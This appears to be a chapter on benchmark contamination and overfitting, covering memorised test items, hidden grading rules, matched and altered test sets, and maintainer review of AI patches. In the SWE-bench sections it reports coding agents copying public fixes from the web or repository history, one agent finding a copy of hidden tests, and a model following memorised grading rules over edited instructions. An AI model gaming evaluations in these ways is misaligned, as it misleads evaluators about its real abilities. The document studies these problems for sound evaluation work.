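Contamination can occur without anyone submitting anything. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested for it in four base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model will normally make up more questions in the same format, but some of these models wrote out other questions from the test set that were not in the input.

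The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just any working solution.

The table shows the percentage of questions each model recited from four of the 20 benchmarks. HumanEval has short programming problems, OpenBookQA has elementary science questions, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

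| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% |

ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, often recited questions in the order of the test file. In one run it wrote out 15 more OpenBookQA questions, 14 of which matched the test exactly. ERNIE and MiMo also reproduced a HumanEval problem with its original misspelling of "example" as "examble". The models had almost certainly seen copies of these tests, but their recitation doesn't show whether anyone included the copies on purpose. Many copies of public test sets are online, and a developer who collects web text can easily pick one up.

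A model can reproduce a test item without having trained on it. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it before, so Qin and colleagues report these matches but warn against treating them as evidence of leakage. A model that reproduces nothing may still have trained on the test. None of the models reproduced any of MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, but the researchers' prompts could have failed to bring out what the models had memorised.

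### What a score owes to leaked questions

Qin and colleagues then marked every recited question as wrong, apparently including those from WinoGrande, and recalculated the average score across the 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

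ERNIE drops from first place to last. The paper says the ranking reverses, which is slightly too strong, because Hy3-preview is ahead of DeepSeek both before and after.

The new scores are hard to interpret, because a model may be able to solve questions it has memorised. ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but 80.1% of the questions leaked, so the highest score it could have got was 19.9%. It answered about 86% of the remaining questions correctly. Either ERNIE is good at school mathematics and would have done well without the leak, or it had seen those questions too and the researchers failed to detect it. The second explanation is quite plausible, since ERNIE recites whole stretches of the test file. Only a test on new questions could show which explanation is right.

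So the adjusted average is a poor estimate of ERNIE's ability, but it shows that ERNIE's lead over MiMo can't be trusted. The lead was about 5 points, and leaked questions contributed about 16 points to ERNIE's score.

### Rules that appear only in the hidden tests

An agent can also memorise how its work will be graded. Terminal-Bench runs hidden tests after each of its command-line tasks. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests require each voice to stay within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention ranges. When Qin and colleagues prompted Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions it had received, it gave all four ranges from the tests.

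Qin and colleagues were repeating an experiment from Schaeffer and Räuker's technical report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed. According to Qin and colleagues, in the report Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules as if they were instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

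The replication found hidden rules on 14.3% of tasks (9 of 63), compared with one task for Kimi K3. This share of tasks isn't directly comparable with the 23.3% figure, which is a share of attempts. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of ten tasks, and states a hidden rule in every attempt at two tasks and in one attempt at each of three others. It has then stated a hidden rule in 26% of attempts (13 of 50), but on 50% of tasks (5 of 10). The share of tasks with at least one such statement can rise as the agent gets more attempts, while the share of attempts doesn't tend to.

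Qin and colleagues allowed one attempt per task, so in their experiment the two shares are equal. Their lower figure could come from a different selection of tasks, a stricter judge or chance. With only 63 tasks, a result of 14.3% is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 25%.

The researchers also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning to prompt it to list its instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro then gave hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6. This method probably finds more of what a model has memorised, but it also encourages the model to invent instructions, and some of these will match the tests by luck. For example, a model could guess sensible vocal ranges from general information about choral music. An automatic judge produced the counts in both experiments, so the paper calls the results "candidates". The edited tasks are better evidence of memorisation, because a model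 that was only guessing sensible rules should have followed the new instructions.

Nobody has measured how much this helped the model's score. In November 2026, the Chinese news site IT之家 (ITHome) reported that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If it had failed an extra 14.3% of the tasks without the hidden rules, it would have scored about 51%, below both. But it might have solved some of those tasks anyway, and it may have used rules on other tasks without stating them.

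Evaluators can reduce the advantage of learning a test's hidden rules by publishing those rules. *Relic* (2026) argues that evaluators should hide test cases but not requirements. If a task asks for a program that reads JSON files, the evaluator can fairly test it on a JSON file that no one has seen. But if the tests also require the program to read YAML, a different format, they add a requirement that the developer couldn't have known about. If the harmony task had stated the vocal ranges, an agent that remembered them would have had no advantage over one that read the instructions.

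### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Hidden requirements and contamination are worse together. OpenAI gave both as reasons when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Some tests reject correct solutions because of a hidden requirement, such as a function named "get_annotation". OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so they had evidently seen those tasks in training.

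A capable agent that has never seen the "get_annotation" problem will probably choose another name and fail, while a weaker one that remembers the original fix will pass. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, rather than progress in software development.

Some past scores are still informative. A model that went from solving 20% of the problems to 60% very likely also became better at programming. Scores are least reliable near the top of the scale, where most of the unsolved problems may be ones an agent can't solve fairly, and small differences between models decide the ranking.

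### Looking up answers during the test

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but agents can often find the solutions while they work, because the problems come from real bugs that programmers fixed long ago and the fixes are public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the results of an audit by the company Cursor of how often agents use these fixes. Cursor sells coding agents and competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, but its own model also did badly in the audit.

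Cursor had an AI agent audit the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting. The auditor saw the problem and everything Claude did, but not whether the attempt passed. It judged that Claude had found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word in 57% of all attempts, and had found it in the project's version history in another 9%. That history came with the test and included changes made after the bug report. The auditor judged that Claude had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out in 63% of the successful attempts.

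Cursor then ran the benchmark again without the old version history and with almost no internet access.

| Model | Usual conditions | Restricted conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than 1 point. Jain concludes that newer, more capable models look up answers far more, although the gaps were generally smaller for OpenAI's models.

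Copied fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't look them up. It apparently could have solved most of those problems without the web, and copied because that was easier. An audit that counts copied answers therefore doesn't measure how much the agent depends on them.

The restricted score doesn't measure programming ability alone either. Blocking the internet stops an agent from reading documentation, which it could do in ordinary work, so the drop in score may exaggerate the effect of looking up fixes. But the model may still remember some fixes from training, even without internet access.

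These restrictions can change a ranking. Cursor compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark with several programming languages. With the restrictions, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, and Claude Opus 4.6 Max rose from fifteenth to eighth. Jain notes that the size of the gaps depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to look up answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers have removed the later version history from their test environments, but Cursor used older copies.

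Agents can find clues in unexpected places. One agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq and couldn't, because the test computer had a newer version installed. It inferred that somebody had fixed the bug and looked for the fix. Another agent found a website with a copy of the benchmark, including its hidden tests.

Evaluators disagree about whether to cut off agents' internet access. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can update software documentation, blocks all network access except to the company that runs the model, and disguises each project's identity. It also checks the agents' actions and compares their text with the original. The researchers confirmed no cases of copying, and judged all the comparison warnings they reviewed to be false alarms.

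Terminal-Bench 3.0 takes the opposite approach and gives agents full internet access, because its maintainers think agents show their capabilities best with all their tools. The instructions tell agents not to look for solutions or hints for the specific task. The maintainers call this "surprisingly effective", but an instruction offers less protection than a blocked connection, especially when an agent has a strong incentive to pass. They also grade in a separate container, which prevents an agent from tampering with the grader.

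A company whose agents will have internet access should test them with it, so that the test matches how they will be used. But the company's new bugs won't have published fixes, so the agent shouldn't be able to find one during the test. Recent bugs from private projects meet both requirements. Jain also recommends private projects and gives Cursor's own benchmark as an example, although outsiders can't easily check that benchmark.

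### The cost of keeping a test useful

Evaluators can limit feedback, generate new environments from fresh seeds, replace some of the tasks regularly (rotation), or retire the benchmark altogether.

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limited feedback | Developers find it harder to improve their agents | Test tasks in training data and answers on the web |
| New seeds | More trials, and a simulator that can generate environments | Faults shared by every environment the simulator produces |
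| Rotation | A steady supply of new tasks | Leakage of tasks still in use |
| Retirement | A complete new test and the loss of comparisons with old scores | The same problems in the new test, unless it works differently |

Limiting feedback takes the evaluator almost no effort, so it makes sense for any hidden test. But it makes it harder for honest developers to fix their systems, because they can't see from a bare score what went wrong. An evaluator can make this easier by giving detailed feedback on separate practice tasks.

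An evaluator can also generate new seeds easily once a simulator exists. If an agent scores 301.5 on one seed but averages 12, testing it on 100 new seeds will soon reveal the low average. But scores vary between seeds, so the evaluator has to either use enough seeds to compare agents fairly or test every agent on the same new seeds and then discard them. Drawing new seeds doesn't work for written tasks such as bug reports.

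Rotating the tasks takes much more work. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and each takes an expert 20 hours to write and check. Replacing a fifth of them every year takes 2,000 hours of expert time. Replacing all of them takes 10,000 hours, but people then have only one year to leak any given task. If only a fifth are replaced, 400 tasks stay the same from one year to the next, so the evaluator can tell whether a change in the average score came from the agents or from the new tasks.

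Scores from two versions of a benchmark may not be comparable even if most of the tasks are the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired faulty tasks, changed the time and computing power available, and removed tasks that had become too easy. If an agent solves 65 out of 100 tasks and the evaluator removes 20 that every agent solves, its score falls from 65% to 56% (45 out of 80). The new score distinguishes better between strong agents, but it is a worse estimate of how often the agent succeeds in actual use if people still give it easy tasks.

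An evaluator who retires a test must also run older models on the new one to compare them with newer models, and some of the older models may no longer be available. Retiring a test helps most if the replacement is harder to learn. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that developers can't train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

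A company that tests agents for its own use can rotate tasks more cheaply than a public benchmark can, because its staff produce new ones as they work. The software company could test each new agent on last month's requests, before any fixes exist outside its own systems. It would still have to pay people to judge the results and keep the requests from vendors who might train on them.

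## Measuring the gap with new and altered tasks

An agent that has learned a benchmark's tasks should do worse on new tasks of the same kind. An evaluator can check for this by running the agent on both, but a lower score on the new tasks doesn't prove that the agent had learned the old ones, because the new tasks may be harder.

### Building a matched set

A *matched set* is a new set of tasks that someone builds by repeating the process that produced the original. The evaluator's procedure goes roughly like this:

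1. Write down where the original authors found their tasks, which ones they rejected, and what they told their annotators.
2. Collect new tasks in the same way, without looking at how any model does on them. Keeping only the tasks that a current model fails would make the new set harder.
3. Compare the difficulty of the two sets using something that can't have learned the original, such as people who have never seen it.
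4. Run every model on both sets with the same harness, time limits and grader.
5. Subtract each model's new score from its original score, and compare these drops across models.

The evaluator has to rerun the original tasks even if developers have published scores for them, because a change of harness alone can move a score by more than 20 points. This happened with DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified.

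The last step is the most useful for distinguishing overfitting from difficulty. A harder set should lower every model's score, so if some models lose a lot and equally good ones lose nothing, the new set can't be much harder. The models whose scores dropped have probably learned something specific to the original tasks.

The new tasks can come from a *private mirror*, a matched set that the evaluator keeps hidden. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends measuring the difference between public and private scores. A lower score on the mirror can come from memorised answers or from tuning to the public tasks, and the evaluator can't tell which. SWE-bench Pro has something similar to a private mirror. According to *TestJack* (2026), a study of faults in coding benchmarks, the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are the only part with published solutions.

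Tasks dated after a model's training data ends don't need to be kept secret, because the model can't have trained on answers that did not yet exist. But bugs from this summer may differ from bugs from two years ago, so a lower score on the newer bugs could reflect a change in the bugs themselves. Comparing two models with different end dates helps to separate these effects. Suppose model A's data ends in January and model B's in June, and B beats A by 12 points on bugs fixed between February and May but by only 5 points on bugs from July onwards. Both models attempted the same bugs in each period, so a general change in difficulty can't easily explain why B's lead shrank. About 7 points of the earlier lead may come from B having seen the fixes in training. This estimate relies on developers reporting the end dates correctly and not updating their models afterwards.

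An evaluator can also make *altered copies* by changing a requirement or some of the starting code in each original task. This takes little work, and each altered task can be compared directly with its original. However, the drop in score can overstate how much memorization raised the original score, because a model that has memorized the original solution may apply it to the altered task and fail where it would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose a model would solve 70% of either set on skill alone. If memorization adds 10 points on the original tasks and lowers the score on the altered ones by 5, the model scores 80% and 65%. The drop is 15 points, although the original score was only 10 points too high.

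### ImageNet and school arithmetic

The best-known matched set is for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) repeated the original collection process to build a new test set. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

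Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning to the old test had inflated the scores, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that reusing the test set had not caused the drop, and that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose images whose labels more annotators had accepted, accuracy returned to about its old level.

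Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a bias in this matching in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht and colleagues had matched images by the proportion of annotators who accepted each label, but they had only a few annotators per image. An image with a doubtful label can get a high acceptance rate by luck, and this happened more often among the new candidates because more of them had doubtful labels. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

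The same kind of test produced a different result for language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a private set of problems designed to resemble the GSM8K arithmetic benchmark. They matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families scored lower at almost every size, but many of the leading models showed little or no drop.

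This pattern makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, although slightly harder arithmetic can also be easy for a strong model. Zhang and colleagues also found that models more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems tended to lose more accuracy on the new ones. They concluded that some models had partly memorised the benchmark, but that even these could solve many new problems. In 2026, ERNIE recited 80% of GSM8K, which suggests that memorisation of the benchmark has persisted.

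### DeepSWE and MaxxBench

DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks written from scratch. According to *TestJack*, they cover 91 code repositories and five languages, and come with hand-written checks meant to accept any correct solution. Since the tasks don't come from old bug fixes, a model had no existing fix to remember or look up.

That protection weakened once the benchmark was public. Version 1.0 dates from around the start of June 2026. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This gave developers a good reason to care about their DeepSWE scores.

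The switch also changed the ranking. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro. The change in scores doesn't measure overfitting, though, because DeepSWE isn't a matched set for SWE-bench Pro. The tasks, projects and graders all changed at once.

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, stays much closer to its original. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. Lo and Lo reported that small changes like this sharply reduced the scores of many agents. In November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported a replication with two models, both under the same harness.

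| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Lo and Lo's article is dated three days earlier, so the evidence about this model probably comes only from the replication.

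Qin and colleagues, who ran the replication, take the drops as a sign that leading models may overfit to particular benchmarks. This could well be right, but both models' scores fell by similar amounts, which would also happen if the altered tasks were harder. In GSM1k, some models' scores held steady, which helped to rule out that explanation, but the replication has no such model.

### Paired tasks and repeated attempts

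With only 89 tasks, chance could also account for part of the drops. The simplest calculation treats each score as 89 independent successes and failures, and treats the two sets of tasks as unrelated. With P for the score on the original tasks and Q for the score on the altered ones,

SE = √(P(1 − P)/89 + Q(1 − Q)/89)

This gives a standard error of 6.9 points for DeepSeek's drop and 6.3 for Kimi's. The 95% interval for DeepSeek would run from about 0 to 27 points, so its drop would be barely distinguishable from chance variation.

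But the tasks come in pairs, and each model made four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. Let p be the model's chance of success on a particular original task, and q its chance on the altered copy. Then

SE² = [Var(p − q) + mean of p(1 − p)/4 + mean of q(1 − q)/2] / 89

The two means measure the chance variation in single attempts, and more attempts at each task reduce them. Var(p − q) measures how much the effect of the alteration varies from task to task, so its contribution shrinks only with more tasks, not more attempts. Pairing keeps it small because a task that is hard in its original form is usually hard in its altered form too, and the subtraction cancels that shared difficulty. Jarmak recommends comparing systems item by item for the same reason.

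Suppose half of the variance in each of DeepSeek's scores comes from differences between tasks and half from luck, and p and q have a correlation of 0.7. The repeated attempts alone would lower the standard error from 6.9 to 5.7 points, and pairing would lower it further to 4.0. The interval for DeepSeek's drop would then run from about 5 to 21 points. Under the same assumptions, Kimi's standard error would be 3.8. These assumptions are invented, but anyone with the per-task results could replace them with measured values.

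The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. This is more reasonable for DeepSWE than for most coding benchmarks, because its 113 tasks come from 91 repositories. In SWE-bench Verified, familiarity with Django improves an agent's results on hundreds of tasks at once.

The drops are therefore probably real for both models, but the 2.5-point difference between them is much too small to show that Kimi has overfit more than DeepSeek.

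The replication also counted only attempts that the grader could score. Leaving out the unscored attempts would hide part of the drop if they were more common on the altered tasks, and exaggerate the drop if they were more common on the original tasks.

### Separating exposure from difficulty

To find out how much of a drop comes from harder tasks, an evaluator needs a model that hasn't seen the original tasks. Here are invented results for two models on the same original and altered sets:

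| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly exposed | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| Unexposed | 74% | 64% | 10 points |

The unexposed model never saw the original tasks, so its 10-point drop estimates how much harder the altered tasks are. Subtracting this from the exposed model's 16-point drop leaves 6 points attributable to exposure. Without the unexposed model, the evaluator might have attributed all 16 points to overfitting.

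The subtraction is fairer because both models score 64% on the altered tasks. If the alterations made every model fail a fifth of the tasks it could solve before, two unexposed models with scores of 80% and 40% would fall to 64% and 32%, drops of 16 and 8 points. An evaluator who compared the stronger model with the weaker one would wrongly attribute 8 points of its drop to exposure. A comparison model with a similar score on the altered tasks is a better choice. Matching the original scores would be a mistake, because exposure may have raised one of them.

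The subtraction also adds noise. If each drop has a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the drops has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so an exposure effect of 6 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2 points would take about 700 tasks, eight times as many as MaxxBench has. It would take fewer if the alterations that hurt one model also tended to hurt the other.

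Models from before June 2026 would be natural comparisons for DeepSWE. The Decoder gives mid-June index results with DeepSWE for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, probably too early for their developers to have trained on the published tasks. Kimi K3 would also be useful because Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with further training. If K3.1 Pro's score dropped much more than K3's, that would suggest something in the further training caused the difference. But Moonshot released K3 in July, after DeepSWE was public, so K3 might also have been exposed to the tasks.

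Even a good comparison can't fully separate memory from skill. The altered tasks test whether an agent notices an unusual requirement, and some models may be worse at this even if they haven't seen any of the tasks. A model that usually capitalises filenames could fail the lowercase version out of habit. To check this, an evaluator could put the same requirement into new tasks. If the model follows it there but ignores it in the altered DeepSWE tasks, memory of the originals is the more likely cause.

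Altering a task can also make it easier, especially if the original was faulty. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after reviewing the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them flawed, while five software developers flagged 249. In one task, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or retired 480 of the tasks. For each revised instruction, a second engineer solved the task from the text alone to confirm that it was possible.

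Agents solved up to 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, whereas OpenAI had reported a best score of 80.3% on the old one. The agents were different, but the repairs very likely account for some of the increase. The 19-point increase doesn't rule out that the agents had been exposed to the original tasks. The score would rise by the same amount if the repairs added 25 points and removing an unfair advantage took away 6. Dan and colleagues blocked agents from retrieving the published fixes during the test, but a model could still remember them from training.

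### Training directly on the test problems

Chen and colleagues found a way to look for overfitting without writing any new problems. In their October 2025 study, they trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another copy on the test problems themselves, then gave both copies the test. They call the relative difference the *Oracle Performance Gap*:

OPG = (score after training on the test − score after ordinary training) / score after training on the test

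If seeing the test problems helps a lot, this should be well above zero. For models trained by reinforcement learning, it was between −0.8% and 1.1% in all eight comparisons, which covered two sizes of Qwen2.5 and four benchmarks of mathematics or medical questions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% on the MATH benchmark before this training and 74.0% afterwards, whichever set of problems it had trained on.

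Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the training and test problems are so alike that the usual split no longer measures generalisation. A more ordinary explanation is that their reinforcement learning may be a poor way to memorise test problems, because the model learns only whether its final answer was correct and never receives a solution to copy. A model that had learned mathematics perfectly from the training problems would also have a gap of zero, so the gap alone can't show that a benchmark is poor.

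They contrast this with supervised training, where models learn from written solutions and the gap ranged from 4.7% to 36%. That contrast is less reliable than it looks, because in five of the eight comparisons the model trained on the test answers scored lower than the same model with no extra training. Its scores are therefore a poor upper limit on what memorisation could achieve. On the medical benchmark, HeadQA, its scores are identical to those of the model with no extra training at both model sizes, which may be a copying error.

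The other experiments were more informative about what the models had learned. In one, the researchers divided MATH into five levels of difficulty and trained a model on each. All five had nearly the same average score across the levels, but those trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones, while those trained on hard problems could still do the easy ones.

In another, they trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of problems that were less and less similar in meaning. The table gives the change, in points, from the untrained model's score.

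| Model size | Most similar | Second | Third | Fourth | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The benefit shrinks at every step for both models, which is fairly convincing. The claim that training did harm on distant problems is weaker, because each group has only 80 problems and the two losses in the last column are of only three and two problems.

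Chen and colleagues also replaced familiar mathematical rules with false ones and asked the models to follow them. The 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones, and the 3B model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the example the researchers describe, the new rule put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, but the model ignored it and used the normal order.

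Three doctoral students checked a sample of 50 of these problems and judged about 95% solvable, so faulty problems can explain only a small part of the drop. But following a strange rule is harder than following a familiar one, and the comparison doesn't include an untrained model. Reinforcement learning may have made the models more rigid, or they may have been just as rigid before it. Testing an unexposed model would help here, as it would with MaxxBench.

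Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with Llama-3-8B, a model from another family, and with questions on medicine and logic. They did not test code generation, so the result may not apply to coding agents.

### The distance from the target remains

A fresh sample of tasks can show that an agent has learned the old sample. It can't show whether either sample resembles the work the agent will do. Let B be the tasks in the benchmark, C all the tasks that the same collection process could have produced, and T the target. The gap then has two parts:

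E_B[S] − E_T[S] = (E_B[S] − E_C[S]) + (E_C[S] − E_T[S])

A matched set comes from C, so comparing it with the original set gives an estimate of the first bracket. That comparison doesn't involve the target, so it places no limit on the second bracket.

The software company in the earlier example gets far more vague requests than the public benchmark contains. Suppose a vendor's agent has memorised some of the public tasks and scores 85% on the benchmark, but 78% on a perfectly matched set that the company builds. The 7-point drop is due to overfitting. The agent will succeed on only 51% of the company's own requests, and the other 27 points of the gap come from the difference between the company's mix of tasks and the benchmark's. The matched set doesn't measure that difference because it copies the benchmark's mix.

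Careful matching makes this worse in one respect. SWE-bench Verified excluded vague issue reports, so a new set built by the same process has to exclude them too, and a closer match reproduces the original bias more exactly. Enlarging the matched set from 100 tasks to 10,000 would make the estimate very precise without removing that bias.

Altered tasks can fall outside C, but only in ways the evaluator thought of. An instruction to use lowercase filenames tests whether an agent reads unusual instructions, but not whether it can work out what a customer means by a slow export page. Jarmak separates the question of whether a benchmark matches the intended work from whether the agent had seen the solutions, and a benchmark can meet either condition without meeting the other. To estimate the remaining 27 points, the company would have to compare benchmark scores with the agent's results on the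 company's own work.

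## Measuring the gap against results in real use

The software company's agent scores 78% on the public benchmark, but neither reweighting that score nor building a matched set can establish how often the agent will succeed on the company's own requests. Two agents could have identical benchmark results even if one solved most of the company's vague requests and the other solved almost none. Somebody has to try both agents on the company's work to tell them apart.

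### Sampling real tasks

The company could measure the gap like this:

1. It lists every request from a recent period, including those that staff would never have given to an agent, and draws some at random.
2. The agent attempts them with the tools, files and time limits it would have in use. If mistakes would be expensive, it works on a copy of the company's systems while an engineer handles the real request.
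3. The people who normally accept or reject such work judge the results without knowing who or what produced them.
4. The company runs the same agent and harness on the benchmark and subtracts the success rate on real requests from the benchmark score.

The random draw matters because an engineer who picks requests that seem suitable will tend to pick clear ones. The company should also wait a month before counting a request as solved if customers often report problems that late.

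For a success rate p and a margin of error m, the number of tasks needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. At a success rate of 60%, a margin of 10 points takes about 92 tasks, and a margin of 5 points takes about 369. If it takes an hour to judge each result, 92 tasks will occupy an engineer for more than two weeks.

Suppose the agent solves 51% of 92 real requests and 78% of 500 benchmark tasks. The measured gap is 27 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the true gap is probably between 16 and 38 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 92 real requests. Even with unlimited benchmark tasks, the margin would be about 10 points.

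The company can estimate its real success rate slightly more precisely by fixing the number of each type in advance, at 18 clear bugs, 28 features and 46 vague requests. This prevents an accidental surplus of easy requests and, with the success rates in the example, reduces the margin of error from 10.2 to 9 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. If half of them come from one customer with an unusual system, the estimate is less precise than calculated.

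### METR's study of maintainers' decisions

The largest difference between a benchmark and real use is sometimes the grader. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this difference for SWE-bench Verified in a March 2026 study. Automated tests grade the benchmark's patches (proposed code changes), but in a real open-source project a maintainer reads each patch and decides whether to accept it.

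METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

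The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before for the same problems. METR did not tell them which patches were AI-written. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the automated tests on about 58% of problems, while maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their patches, or 34% after adjustment. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

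The adjusted difference is very likely real, but its standard error of 2.7 leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. This alone would put the adjusted difference between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the AI patches look worse. But METR helped the models by removing stray debugging files and telling maintainers not to require new tests.

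METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as one that maintainers would reject. In its check of 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. That rate is lower than OpenAI's finding of faults in at least 16% of the benchmark's problems, but a result of 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

The evidence about trends is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the slower growth could easily be chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score. These results are too weak to conclude that the gap between benchmark progress and useful progress is growing.

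The agents also had only one attempt at each patch. In ordinary work, a reviewer asks for changes and the author makes them, so many rejected patches might have become acceptable after a comment or two. If one round of comments had fixed half of the patches that passed the tests but failed review, maintainers would have accepted about 40% of the models' patches instead of 23%, before any adjustment. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the agents are incapable of writing acceptable code.

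The study measures a difference in grading more than a difference in tasks, because the maintainers judged the same patches for the same problems as the automated tests did. The software company could therefore face a gap from stricter reviewers as well as the one from its vague requests. It can't add METR's 24 points to its own 27, because its reviewers may be more lenient than open-source maintainers, and a vague request may fail for different reasons.

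### Comparing simulated and real robots

Robotics researchers have a similar problem with simulators, and they often deal with it by testing several agents both in the simulator and in the real world. In the best-known early study, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles and built a copy of it in the Habitat simulator. They ran nine navigation programs along the same routes in both rooms, 810 runs in total, and the half in the real room took 40.5 hours.

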